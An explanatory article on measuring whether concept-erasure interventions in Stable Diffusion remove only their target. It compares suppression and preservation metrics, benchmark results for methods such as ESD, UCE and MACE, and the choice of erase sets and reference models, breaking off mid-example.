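# Measuring whether a model intervention removes only its target: suppression, preservation and controls

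## What it means for an intervention to be selective

A text-to-image model draws a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Stable Diffusion, the openly released model behind most of the research on this subject, learned to do this from an enormous collection of captioned pictures from the internet, so it can imitate Van Gogh. Suppose its owner changes the model so that it no longer paints like Van Gogh. It is simple to test for his style by typing in his name and looking at the result. But someone must also check whether the model still paints like Monet, whose work has much in common with Van Gogh's, and whether it still draws dogs. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, warn that erasing Van Gogh may alter how a model renders other Impressionists, and that existing evaluations mostly look for the erased concept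 and give little attention to the rest.

An intervention changes a trained model's weights or internal activations to alter a chosen behaviour. The target concept is what the intervention should suppress, here Van Gogh's style. A selective intervention suppresses the target concept and leaves everything else unchanged. Any harm to the model's other behaviour is called collateral damage. Research on such interventions in image models is usually called concept erasure or concept unlearning.

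### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which produces a picture by removing noise in small steps. It has three parts. A text encoder turns the words of the prompt into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent them. A denoising network, the U-Net, works on a compressed version of the picture. A decoder expands the finished result into pixels.

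Generation starts from a grid of random numbers, and the seed is the number that fixes this grid. At each step the network predicts how much of the current grid is noise, and the program takes some of that noise away; 50 steps is a common choice. To make the picture follow the prompt, the program asks for two predictions at every step, one with the prompt and one without, and exaggerates the difference between them:

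$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

Here $z_t$ is the grid at step $t$, $c$ is the embedded prompt and $\epsilon$ is the predicted noise. A new seed gives a different dog for the same prompt. The same prompt, seed and settings give the same dog, so one can make a paired comparison by running the original and the changed model from identical noise to see what the intervention did to that picture.

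The prompt enters the U-Net through its cross-attention layers, and many interventions act there. Each layer computes a query from each patch of the image, and a key and a value from each word by multiplying the word's embedding by the weight matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$. The better a word's key matches a patch's query, the more that word's value contributes to the patch. The text encoder also passes information from earlier words to later ones, so in "a Van Gogh painting of a field" the embedding of "field" contains some information about the painter.

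An activation is what a layer computes for one input, so it changes with every prompt, seed and step even though the weights stay fixed. *SAeUron* (Cywiński and Deja, 2025) works on blocks whose activations at a single step form a 16 by 16 grid, with 1,280 numbers for each patch of the picture.

### The main kinds of intervention

Fine-tuning continues a model's training for a short while on a new objective. The standard example is ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which trains the network to steer away from the target whenever a prompt names it. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, keep a frozen copy of the original network, with predictions $\epsilon^*$, and train the changed network to answer the target's name $c$ with

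$$\epsilon^*(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(z_t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t)]$$

This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed, so the difference that normally moves a picture towards Van Gogh's style now moves it away, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. The procedure needs no training images beyond those the model can generate. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention weights and suits removing a named style. The other, ESD-u, changes the remaining weights, and its designers recommend it for concepts such as nudity, which must be removed even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

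A closed-form weight edit skips training and solves an equation for the new weights. UCE (Unified Concept Editing) does this for the cross-attention matrices, redirecting the target's name to a replacement while holding a list of other concepts in place. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, choose the new matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i \in E}\|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P}\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

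The first sum runs over the concepts to edit and sends each to a new value $v_i^*$, such as the value "art" had before the edit. The second sum runs over the concepts to preserve and penalises any change to them. The formula therefore includes both aims of a selective intervention, but it has no term to protect concepts missing from the list $P$. It also uses only word embeddings, so researchers still have to generate the Monet images and check them.

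Steering adds a direction to the model's activations while it runs, or subtracts one, and leaves the weights alone. Gaintseva, Oncescu and colleagues (2025), in *CASteer*, find the direction from pairs of prompts such as "a picture of a man, baroque style" and "a picture of a man". They record the cross-attention outputs for both, average each over the patches of the picture, and take the difference; averaging over many such pairs makes the direction more precise. Scaled to length one, this difference is the steering vector $v$. During generation each activation $a$ becomes

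$$a' = a - \beta\,\max(\langle v, a\rangle, 0)\,v$$

The inner product $\langle v, a\rangle$ measures how much of the concept a patch contains, so the rule subtracts more where there is more of the concept and nothing where the product is negative. $\beta$ sets the strength. The rule acts on a Van Gogh, but also on anything else that has a positive product with $v$. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *RASteer*, try to fix this by removing from $v$ some of what it shares with a list of concepts to keep.

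The last kind of intervention suppresses features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an activation as a sum of a few learned features. Cywiński and Deja score each feature by how much more strongly it responds to images with the target than to images without it, and select those above a threshold. While the model generates an image, they multiply the selected features by a negative number wherever they are unusually active, which goes further than setting them to zero. They then convert the features back into an activation, add the part that the autoencoder did not reproduce, and pass the result to the next block.

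Three more methods recur in the evidence, all of them built at least partly on fine-tuning:

- MACE, from Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *MACE*, combines a closed-form edit with a small fine-tuned module for each target, so that it can erase up to 100 concepts together.
- AdvUnlearn, from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, fine-tunes the text encoder against adversarial prompts (wordings optimised to bring the erased concept back) while penalising changes on a set of ordinary prompts.
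- STEREO, from Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues (2024), in *STEREO*, first searches for adversarial prompts that revive the target and then erases the target, with those prompts in view, from a fresh copy of the original model.

A weight edit is saved in the model's files. Steering and feature ablation must be applied each time the model runs, so they are easy to undo or combine, but anyone who has the files can also easily leave them out. Not every method suits every architecture. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) treats UCE as applicable to any model with linear cross-attention projections, but rules out MACE for image models that do not work by denoising. *SHIFT* (2026) adapts steering, already familiar from language models, to newer transformer-based image models.

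### Suppression and preservation as two quantities

Judging any of these interventions requires two sets of prompts. The erase set $E$ contains prompts that the intervention should affect, and the preserve set $P$ contains prompts that it should not. The boundary between them is open to dispute, since "a swirling night sky in thick paint" could belong to either. Within the preserve set, Monet is a near control, meaning a concept that resembles the target, and dogs are an unrelated control.

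Write $M_0(p,s)$ for the image that the original model makes from prompt $p$ and seed $s$, and $M_1(p,s)$ for the changed model's image. Let $t(x)$ be 1 if image $x$ shows the target and 0 if it does not. Let $\text{sim}(x,y)$ be some measure of similarity that runs from 0 to 1 and equals 1 for identical images. Then

$$\text{suppression} = \operatorname*{mean}_{p\in E,\;s}\big[\,t(M_0(p,s)) - t(M_1(p,s))\,\big]$$

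$$\text{preservation} = \operatorname*{mean}_{p\in P,\;s}\big[\,\text{sim}(M_0(p,s),\,M_1(p,s))\,\big]$$

Suppose the original model produces a recognisable Van Gogh for 95 of 100 prompts in the erase set, and the changed model does so for 5. Suppression is the difference between the two rates, 0.90. If the original model had produced only 60, the same 5 after the change would give 0.55, so the calculation has to include the rate before the change. Neither suppression nor preservation is enough alone to show that an intervention is selective, because a model that returns grey static for every prompt suppresses Van Gogh completely, and an unchanged model preserves Monet and dogs perfectly.

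Researchers agree on the two requirements but not on how strict each should be. For Srivatsan and colleagues, a model keeps its utility if it still shows the concepts that people ask for, averaged over all concepts except the target. A model that now draws a different dog when asked for a dog would pass. Lu and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call specificity: the whole distribution of outputs for an unrelated prompt should stay close to the original model's. A model that used to draw many breeds and now draws only spaniels would fail. The paired formula above can be stricter still, because with a similarity measure that responds to fine detail, it requires the same dog in the same pose. On the target side, Lu and colleagues separate efficacy, which concerns the exact target phrase, from generality, which extends to its synonyms. They also want the replacement picture to look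 natural, which a suppression score alone does not measure.

*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026) defines erasure more strictly than preservation. Erasure requires that the target appear with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for every possible prompt, while preservation requires that the activations for non-target prompts move by less than $\gamma$ on average. The strict erasure condition makes sense because a determined user will look for the one prompt that works. The preservation condition is more lenient than it may appear, because an average can hide severe damage to one concept. If the preserve set covers 100 concepts in equal shares and the intervention severely damages only Monet, Monet counts for just 1% of the average.

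Nobody can test every prompt, so Wang and colleagues approximate the two sets with four families of prompts. For each target, they generate around 200 images per family, using the same seeds before and after the intervention. If the target is "horse", the erase set consists of direct prompts, which name the animal, and indirect prompts, which only hint at it ("a jockey at the racetrack"). Neighbour prompts ask for a donkey or a pony, and control prompts ask for something unrelated.

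Both formulas measure preservation against the original model. The other candidate for the reference model is one trained from the start without any Van Gogh, and its Monet-style images might also differ a little from the original model's.

### Why people want selective interventions

Copyright concerns motivated much of the early work on selective removal. Users found that a prompt such as "art in the style of [artist]" could get a model to imitate living painters, and several artists sued the makers of Stable Diffusion. A provider that wants to remove one painter's style would also want to keep the other styles, because they are part of what it sells.

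The same problem arises when the target is a person's identity, which *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026) tries to remove from a model to protect privacy. Lu and colleagues give the example of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. A model that must stop producing Walker's face should still produce Wesley's, although the two share a first name and their portraits start from a similar vague outline of a face.

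In safety work the target is more often explicit or violent imagery, and the preserve set is nearly everything else that people draw, including clothed people. The alternatives to an intervention are poor. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* reports that retraining Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU-hours, and few providers could repeat that for each new complaint. An output filter takes little compute, but anyone who has the code can remove it.

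Researchers also use interventions to test hypotheses about what the parts of a model do. Cywiński and Deja start from earlier findings that different cross-attention blocks specialise in different visual aspects, such as style or objects. They choose one block for removing styles and a neighbouring one for removing objects, and show how the pictures change when each block is disabled. If the first block carries style, disabling it while the model draws a dog in the style of Van Gogh should remove the brushwork and leave the dog. If the dog is distorted too, the block may carry style or something that every picture needs, and the experiment does not distinguish the two. If the dog survives but Monet's style disappears along with Van Gogh's, the block seems to carry style in general rather than Van Gogh's in particular.

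If a single feature of a sparse autoencoder responds strongly to Van Gogh images, that is only a correlation. To claim that the feature carries his style, one needs to show that disabling it affects his style and little else. A company may accept some collateral damage and tell its customers about it, but such damage is evidence against a claim about what a component does.

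## Read target and non-target results together

Suppose a paper reports that, after an intervention, a detector finds cats in only 1% of the pictures a model generates from prompts about cats. The intervention may have removed cats and little else. Or it may have damaged the model so badly that it can no longer generate a recognisable picture of anything. The detector may be missing cats that a person would see. Or the original model may rarely have generated cats from those prompts.

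The 1% is the same in all four cases, so telling them apart requires the original model's rate on the same prompts, both models' results on prompts for other things, and a person to look at some of the pictures.

### EMMA's results for objects

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) built a benchmark that measures both target and non-target results. It covers 206 target concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 artists' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of unsafe content. For each target, they apply an intervention, generate 30 images per prompt and run a classifier suited to the domain. For objects they use ML-Decoder, a network that lists the everyday objects in a picture, and for celebrities they use a face recogniser that can identify 2,300 people.

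The erasing score is the percentage of images in which the classifier does not find the target. Some prompts name the target, alone or fused with another word ("cutecat"). Others use a synonym such as "kitten", or a short or long description that avoids the name. The retaining score is the percentage of images in which the classifier finds the non-target concept that the prompt asked for. Wei and colleagues compute it for randomly chosen concepts from the same domain and for five similar ones. After erasing cats, for example, they might ask for a bicycle (random) and a dog (similar).

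Two of the five interventions are new here. CA trains the model until its output for "cat" matches its output for a broader word such as "animal". FMN (Forget-Me-Not) trains the model to give the target's name almost no weight in cross-attention. FMN runs on a later version of Stable Diffusion (SD), so it needs its own baseline. These are the averages over all objects, with prompts that name the concept:

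| Model | Target absent (%) | Random concepts retained (%) | Similar concepts retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD v1.4, unmodified | 5.7 | 94.4 | 94.5 |
| CA | 16.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| ESD | 89.7 | 87.8 | 74.6 |
| UCE | 82.6 | 93.4 | 86.0 |
| MACE | 98.6 | 91.6 | 79.4 |
| SD v2.1, unmodified | 7.3 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| FMN | 5.8 | 75.0 | 80.3 |

Retention alone is a poor basis for ranking these interventions. CA would come first, within 0.3 points of the unmodified model, but only because it hardly acts, and the target still appears in 83.5% of its images. A weak intervention can also do harm. FMN erases nothing, yet scores on random concepts fall by 17.9 points.

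MACE has the best erasing score. The target appears in 94.3% of the original model's images and in 1.4% after MACE, a fall of 92.9 points. Random concepts fall by 2.8 points and similar ones by 15.1. Subtracting the second kind of fall from the first gives a difference of differences:

$$(94.3 - 1.4) - (94.4 - 91.6) = 90.1$$

$$(94.3 - 1.4) - (94.5 - 79.4) = 77.8$$

General damage explains very little of what happened to the target. If MACE had simply damaged the whole model, cats, bicycles and dogs would all have disappeared at similar rates, and both results would be near zero. The comparison is fair here because all three rates start at about 94%. With unequal starting rates, the same damage could lower one group's rate by more points than another's.

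The subtraction also hides how much each method erases and how much it damages other concepts. When the loss on random concepts is subtracted, ESD scores 77.4 and UCE 75.9, which is nearly the same. But ESD erases more of the target and does more damage elsewhere. It loses 6.6 points on random concepts and 19.9 on similar ones, while UCE loses 1.0 and 8.5. Someone who cares a lot about collateral damage would prefer UCE despite its slightly lower score.

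The retention figures are also averages, and the survey *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) warns that broad averages may hide severe damage in a small region close to the target. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (HUB), by Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), gives an example. After ESD erased the cartoon character Pikachu, the prompt "yellow bird" worked in 8 of 10 images, down from 10. "Minion" worked in 2, down from 9, and "banana" in 2, down from 8. Ten images per word is a small sample, but the drops for "minion" and "banana" are unlikely to be due to chance.

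Subtracting the non-target drop from the target drop can raise an intervention's score when it changes things it should have left alone. In EMMA's celebrity domain, MACE cuts the target's appearance from 89.7% to 2.7%, a drop of 87.0 points, while the recognition rate for random other celebrities rises from 78.7% to 89.9%. The portraits of the other celebrities have plainly changed, but the subtraction adds their 11.2-point rise to the target's drop. The result is 98.2 points, although the target's rate could have fallen by at most 89.7.

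The art-style results are the best argument for reporting both target and non-target scores. When prompts name the artist, ESD scores 98.3 for erasure and MACE scores 96.4, so they perform similarly on the target alone. The unmodified model successfully produces other artists' styles in 67.5% of images. That rate falls to 62.4% with MACE and to 31.3% with ESD.

### When the whole model is damaged

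HUB contains a clear example of a broken model. Selective Amnesia (SA), an intervention adapted from continual learning techniques, reduces the share of images containing the target from 64.9% to 17.3%, averaged over HUB's four target categories. UCE reduces it only to 25.0%, so SA does better on this measure.

Moon and colleagues also pick, for each target, the 100 dictionary words that an image-text model places closest to it, and count how often a simple prompt for each word still works. The success rate is 59.2% for the original model, 53.5% after UCE and 13.1% after SA. SA therefore lowers the success rate by 47.6 points for the target and 46.1 points for these other words, a difference of 1.5 points. For UCE, the difference is 34.2 points.

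SA's damage probably extends beyond those words, which are close to the target. On 30,000 ordinary photo captions, SA raises the FID, a measure of how far a set of generated images is from real photographs, from 13.2 to 32.6, while UCE raises it only to 13.8.

General and local damage can also occur together. In tests by Wang and colleagues, STEREO removes the target from 99.8% of images when the prompt names it. On a scale where the original model scores 100, unrelated controls fall to 70.8 and neighbouring concepts to 18.0. They call the difference between these two scores, here 52.8 points, the DamageGap, and use it to separate harm to neighbours from a general decline. The gap can only be interpreted alongside both scores, because it would be zero for an untouched model and also for one that returns static.

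### When the detector fails

People usually test a detector on ordinary pictures and then use it on images from an altered model. The supplement to *EMMA* reports a test of detectors on such images. The researchers used MACE, UCE and ESD to erase four objects (bicycle, backpack, cat and fire hydrant), sampled 50 images per object and intervention, and labelled the objects in them by hand. They compared each detector's list of objects with the human list using the Jaccard index, which is the number of objects on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If a person sees a woman, a handbag and a backpack and the detector reports only the first two, the index is 2/3.

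ML-Decoder scored 0.970 on the original model's images and averaged 0.678 on images from the three changed models. The other two candidates' scores fell further, from 0.965 to 0.507 for CLIP, a network that matches images to text, and from 1.000 to 0.368 for the captioning model ShareGPT4V.

The comparison is not quite even, because the original images all came from prompts that named the object, while some of the others came from indirect descriptions, which may produce more cluttered scenes. The index also covers every object in the picture, so it does not measure how often ML-Decoder misses a surviving cat. But the comparison shows that a detector's accuracy on the original model's images can't be assumed to hold for the changed model's.

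A detector that misses surviving cats makes suppression look too strong, and one that misses slightly odd bicycles makes collateral damage look too large. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) runs four detectors on both the erase set and the preserve set, which guards against errors peculiar to any one of them. This helps less with images that all the detectors misclassify, and in EMMA's check all three detectors got worse together. The remedy is to label some of the changed model's images from both sets by hand.

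### When the prompts never produced the target

In EMMA, the unmodified Stable Diffusion model already gets an erasing score of 96.0 on short descriptions of celebrities, because it rarely draws the right person from a description such as "a comedian and actor known for his observational humor". An intervention can therefore add at most four points. ESD scores 99.2, UCE 99.7 and MACE 97.9, gains of only 3.2, 3.7 and 1.9 points. CA scores 90.7, so the target appears more often after the intervention than before it.

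The researchers had left out celebrities whom Stable Diffusion could not draw reliably, and the model draws the remaining ones in about 90% of images when the prompt names them. They also asked four native English speakers to match a sample of the descriptions to the right concept out of five, and 93% of the answers for short celebrity descriptions were correct. The model still failed to identify the celebrities from their descriptions, so checking prompts with human readers is no substitute for running them through the original model.

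Without the unmodified model's scores, an intervention can also seem to work better on some prompts than on others. CA scores 16.5 when the prompt names an object and 40.6 when it uses a synonym. But the unmodified model scores 40.9 on the synonyms, so CA's higher score there is not evidence that it works better on them.

Low baselines also make retention look worse than it is. MACE's retention score on random logos is only 36.9%, but the original model scores just 43.5%. The 6.6-point drop is much smaller than the 36.2-point drop ESD causes in other artists' styles.

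This problem is long-standing in tests of unsafe content. Many papers use I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts for inappropriate images. Moon and colleagues report that only 2.8% of the resulting images have a better-than-even chance of containing nudity according to NudeNet, a common nudity detector, so an erased model that produces nudity in 2% of I2P images has achieved almost nothing. Their own prompts for unsafe content produce nudity in 64.7% of the original model's images, compared with 33.9% for I2P when the same detector scores both sets. On these stronger prompts, UCE reduces the rate only to 60.3%. It also keeps nearly all of the model's ability to draw related things, which is expected when an intervention does so little. For celebrities, UCE cuts the target from 62.8% to 0.1%, so a method that works on one kind of target may do almost nothing on another.

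Baselines can vary widely between targets even when their average is fairly high. With Wang and colleagues' indirect prompts, which hint at the target without naming it, the original model draws the target in an average of 58.7% of images, but the standard deviation across the five targets is 38 points. There must have been much less to remove for some targets than for others, so the baseline belongs next to each target's result as well as next to the average.

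Keeping only the prompts on which the original model succeeded solves the problem if both models then use the same seeds. With new seeds, some of those prompts would fail even without an intervention, because the original model succeeded on them by chance, and the analyst would count those failures as suppression.

### Which benchmarks measure both sides

Wei and colleagues compare EMMA with ten earlier benchmarks. Five of them (SLD, CCE, Ring-A-Bell, UnlearnDiffAtk and MFC) didn't test whether models retained other concepts. SLD is the source of the I2P prompts. The other four come from research on attacks, which looks for inputs that bring back an erased concept, so it makes sense for them to measure only the target. Their scores are still a poor basis for choosing an intervention, because a model that can't draw anything will resist every attack.

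Later benchmarks gradually added tests of non-target concepts. UnlearnCanvas and CPDM tested random ones, HUB and EraseBench tested both random and similar ones, and *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* tested only similar ones, using hierarchies such as vehicle, car and red car. Papers that propose new interventions have been slower to add such tests. Of the nine that Wei and colleagues list, six tested random concepts, three tested no non-target concepts, and none tested similar concepts. The count depends somewhat on definitions, since Moon and colleagues credit MACE with a test of related concepts, though only from fixed word lists.

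Most of the recent work reports both target and non-target results. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) generates 100 images of the target, 25 for each of several concepts from the same domain, and 5,000 from general captions. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) computes the erasure rate for both the target and the concepts that should stay, so the two results are directly comparable. For the concepts that should stay, it treats any rise above the original model's rate as damage.

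*Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (2026) measures suppression and unintended damage in the same picture. After its intervention on Van Gogh's style, the score for the style fell by 79.3%, and the score for the other things the prompts mentioned fell by 12.4%. This test is demanding because the model has to drop one part of a prompt and still follow the rest.

Several papers now explicitly state that target and non-target results belong together. George, Murata and colleagues (2026) argue in *TILDE* that a model which forgets the target but gets worse at harmless prompts has not approximated unlearning, and *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) says the two results should be interpreted jointly. Target-only reporting continues, however. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) criticizes most benchmarks for emphasizing the strength of erasure, and EMMA's list includes one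 2026 method, PGCE, with no retention test.

Shared software may help. *eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) provides a library that runs twelve interventions through nine metrics, two of which measure retention. One retention metric uses prompts supplied by the user, so its usefulness depends on how well the user chooses controls. The library measures basic erasure on I2P, where the original model already produces target content at a low rate, so the baseline is essential for interpreting the results.

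Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) score interventions in *M-ErasureBench* by how often the target reappears. With ordinary text prompts, the unmodified model produces the target in 96.1% of images, so the prompts reliably elicit it. ESD reduces this to 26.5%, UCE to 18.5%, and Receler, which uses adversarial training, to 15.0%, the lowest rate. Receler also removes the target most thoroughly in HUB, but it cuts the success rate on related words from 59.2% to 31.6%, while UCE leaves that rate at 53.5%.

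## Decide what should change and what should stay

The scores in the last section all depend on predefined lists of prompts where the model's responses should or should not change. To draw up these lists, researchers must decide what the target includes and which reference model to measure changes against. Researchers make both choices differently, and the same intervention can pass or fail depending on those choices.

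### Erase and preserve sets in a tree of concepts

SEE, the benchmark in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, arranges concepts in a tree. Broad classes such as "vehicle" are at the top, objects such as "car" and "bus" come below them, and objects with attributes, such as "red car", are at the bottom. If $U$ is the set of all concepts in the tree and $e$ is the target, then

$$E = \{e\} \cup \{\text{every concept below } e\}, \qquad P = U \setminus E$$

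Target accuracy is how often a detector still finds the erased concept, averaged over the prompts in $E$, and it should be low. Preserve accuracy is how often it finds the concept the prompt asked for, averaged over $P$, and it should be high.

Each object in SEE has 64 prompts, because size, colour and material can each be absent or take one of three values. The 79 objects therefore give 5,056 prompts. Erasing "car" puts all 64 car prompts in the erase set. Erasing "red car" puts only 16 there, and "car", "blue car" and "small car" move to the preserve set.

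The rule only runs down the tree, so it doesn't properly handle broader concepts above the target. If the target is "car", then "vehicle" is in the preserve set, but the original model sometimes draws a car when prompted with "vehicle". The changed model should presumably draw buses and trucks instead. No way of sorting prompts can express this requirement, because it concerns which pictures the model draws for the same prompt.

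Some prompts outside the tree evoke the target without naming it. In *Erasing with Precision*, Fuchi and Takagi (2025) asked Stable Diffusion for a musician in front of "a landmark of Paris" and got both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe. If the Eiffel Tower is the target, the musician and the arch should stay. They also found that "a painting of starry night" still produced Van Gogh's style after an intervention called SPM, which was meant to erase it. An erase set built only from names would miss both prompts.

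### The disagreement over kittens

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces the EraseBench benchmark, in which erasing "cat" should also remove "kitten" and "tabby" but preserve "tiger" and "cheetah". EMMA also treats "kitten" as a synonym, so failing to generate a kitten raises the erasing score. Similarly, George and colleagues exclude synonyms, subtypes and parts of the target when they choose related concepts to retain during training.

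Wang and colleagues, by contrast, count it as damage if the changed model can no longer draw a neighbour of the target. Their neighbours include "kitten" as well as "lynx" for "cat", "puppy" and "labrador" for "dog", and "foal" and "mare" for "horse".

The difference comes from how they find neighbours. For each target, they take ten plausible candidates and three unrelated controls, and average the model's activations over 50 prompts per concept. They keep the candidates whose average is close to the target's. This is a sensible way to find concepts that an intervention is likely to affect, but the concepts closest to "dog" are often kinds of dog, so the preserve set tends to fill with subtypes.

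Wang and colleagues require that the target, here horses, almost never appear, whatever the prompt, but they also want "mare" to keep working. A picture of a mare is a picture of a horse, so no intervention could do both unless the detector treats the two as different things. Their detector does, because it gives each image only one of 65 labels. Some of the conflict they find between erasing and preserving may therefore come from how they separated the target from what should stay, though this cannot explain the loss of donkeys or lynxes.

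An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the original model gets every prompt right, and two interventions on "cat" leave these success rates:

| Prompt | Model A (%) | Model B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 2 |
| kitten | 6 | 90 |
| lynx | 84 | 84 |
| tiger | 90 | 90 |

Which model is better on the same images depends on whether kittens are part of the target. If they are, model A removes 96% of the target on average and model B removes only 54%, while both keep 87% of the rest, so A is clearly better. If kittens should stay, both models remove 98% of the target, but A keeps only 60% of the rest and B keeps 88%, so B is clearly better.

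The right boundary depends on the purpose. A service that must not show cats must not show kittens either. A researcher who claims that a feature responds to labradors needs the other breeds in the preserve set, and the paper should then name the target as "labrador". Publishing the result for each word lets readers recompute the scores under the boundary they care about.

### Mixed prompts and what replaces the target

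SEE also has prompts that name the target together with something else, such as "a blue couch and a potted plant". If "couch" is the target, this prompt belongs in the erase set, but the picture should still contain the plant. The plant also should not turn blue, a fault that SEE found to be more common after erasure. A single score for the prompt can't capture these different results, so the couch, the plant and the plant's colour need separate checks.

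These checks don't specify what should replace the couch. The model could draw bare floor, an armchair or a different room. Fuchi and Takagi argue that the replacement should be similar in kind to the target. For example, a model with Elon Musk removed should draw another person when prompted with "a photo of Elon Musk", and one with R2D2 removed should draw another robot.

Their evaluation method, EraseEval, turns this into a score. A multimodal language model captions the original model's image and the changed model's image for the same prompt, and a text encoder $T$ converts the captions into embeddings. The score is

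$$M_1 = \lambda \cos\big(T(\text{caption}),\, T(\text{caption}_{\text{changed}})\big)$$

The cosine is close to 1 when the captions have similar meanings. The factor $\lambda$ is 0 if both the captioner and a separate detector find the target in the changed model's image, and 1 otherwise. A different man on the same stage would score well and a landscape would score badly.

The weakness is in $\lambda$, because an unchanged image will have the most similar caption. If the captioner or the detector misses the target in that image, a complete failure to erase the target scores close to the maximum.

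EraseEval has three more scores. $M_2$ compares images from prompts that evoke the target without naming it, and $M_3$ and $M_4$ measure how well the changed model follows ordinary captions and how realistic its images are. Fuchi and Takagi combine the four with a geometric mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one score is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.52 instead of 0.70. The combined number doesn't show which score was low.

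The choice of replacement also affects collateral damage. Many interventions redirect the target's name to another concept, called an anchor. *SELECT* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) kept the intervention fixed and varied only the anchor for ten targets. Anchors that overlapped with the target left more of it in place. Unrelated anchors suppressed it more strongly but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise came from anchors in the same category as the target but without its defining attributes. For a cat, that might be a dog. This ranking depends partly on the paper's score, which does not increase with suppression beyond a set threshold.

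Zhang and colleagues describe a boundary as a replacement for the target and a list of nearby concepts to keep. George and colleagues object to choosing any replacement, because the choice can bias the result. Their alternative depends on the choice of reference model.

### The original model or a retrained one

The original model is the easier reference to use because it already exists and can make a matching image for every prompt and seed. Those images are usually what a tester needs for the preserve set, but they are much less useful for the erase set because they show only what should disappear.

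A model trained from scratch without the unwanted data shows both what should change and what should stay. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) treats this model as the gold standard that the changed model should be indistinguishable from. But each new target would need another expensive training run.

Researchers use a substitute that takes less compute. George and colleagues fine-tune Stable Diffusion v1.5 on UnlearnCanvas, a collection of pictures in 50 styles, and treat the result as the original model. They then fine-tune a fresh copy of v1.5 with one style left out and use it as the reference. *FADE UnlearnCanvas*, a public download page, has a model trained on all 50 styles, so others can skip the first step.

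The substitute is flawed because Stable Diffusion had already learned from Van Gogh's paintings before fine-tuning. The reference model's training excluded only the UnlearnCanvas version of his style, which George and colleagues note differs from his paintings in colour, brushwork and composition.

The original and the retrained model disagree most on prompts that name the target. When Cho and colleagues prompted retrained models for Van Gogh, the models produced images in a consistent but different style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds, across training seeds. Some of this may be the real Van Gogh style, left over from the earlier training. Two interventions, ESD and EDiff, produced images with no particular style. At least 98% of these images passed a style classifier, but the edited models did not behave like a model that had never learned the style.

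Something similar happens with text. When asked what an invented author's father did for a living, retrained language models gave plausible jobs such as dermatologist or videographer. Models that had unlearned the answer often produced repeated words or gibberish, and some gave an "I don't know" answer.

Cho and colleagues add that if a model responds to one painter's name with a style-free picture, it reveals what someone removed. That matters if the removal is meant to be private. A provider that only has to stop imitations of the painter can accept such a picture.

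The two references can also disagree on the preserve set. In the same experiments, the original model got 98% of non-target styles right and the retrained one 93%. Most of that gap may be because Cho and colleagues left out Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh together, so when one was the target, the retrained model had not learned the other two either. If the test covered all 49 other styles, those two would account for about four of the five percentage points. A retrained reference should leave out exactly what the erase set covers.

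### The closest distribution without the target

George and colleagues derive an ideal result from the original model, so their target distribution needs no retraining. They measure distance with the KL divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as $p$ puts more probability on images that are rare under $q$. The derivation has three steps.

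1. Give each image $x$ a forget energy $E_c(x) \ge 0$, which is high if the image clearly shows the target concept $c$ and 0 if it does not. (It has nothing to do with the erase set $E$.)
2. Consider every possible changed model $p(x\mid y)$, where $y$ is the prompt, and keep those whose average energy over all prompts and images is at most a chosen limit $\delta$.
3. Among these, choose the one with the smallest average KL divergence from the original model, $p_{\text{pre}}(x \mid y)$.

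To solve this, put a price $\beta$ on each unit of energy. At the optimum, $\log(p/p_{\text{pre}}) + \beta E_c$ must be equal for all images that share a prompt. Otherwise, shifting a little probability from an image with a higher value to one with a lower value would improve the result. Rearranging gives

$$p^*(x\mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{pre}}(x\mid y)\,e^{-\beta E_c(x)}}{Z(y)}$$

where $Z(y)$ rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to 1. A stricter limit $\delta$ means a larger $\beta$.

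Suppose the target is "cat" and the prompt is "a pet on a sofa". Let $\beta$ be 4.6, so that an energy of 1 multiplies an image's probability by 0.01:

| Image | Original share | Energy | Factor | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 60% | 1 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 1.5% |
| dog | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 73.9% |
| rabbit | 10% | 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 24.6% |

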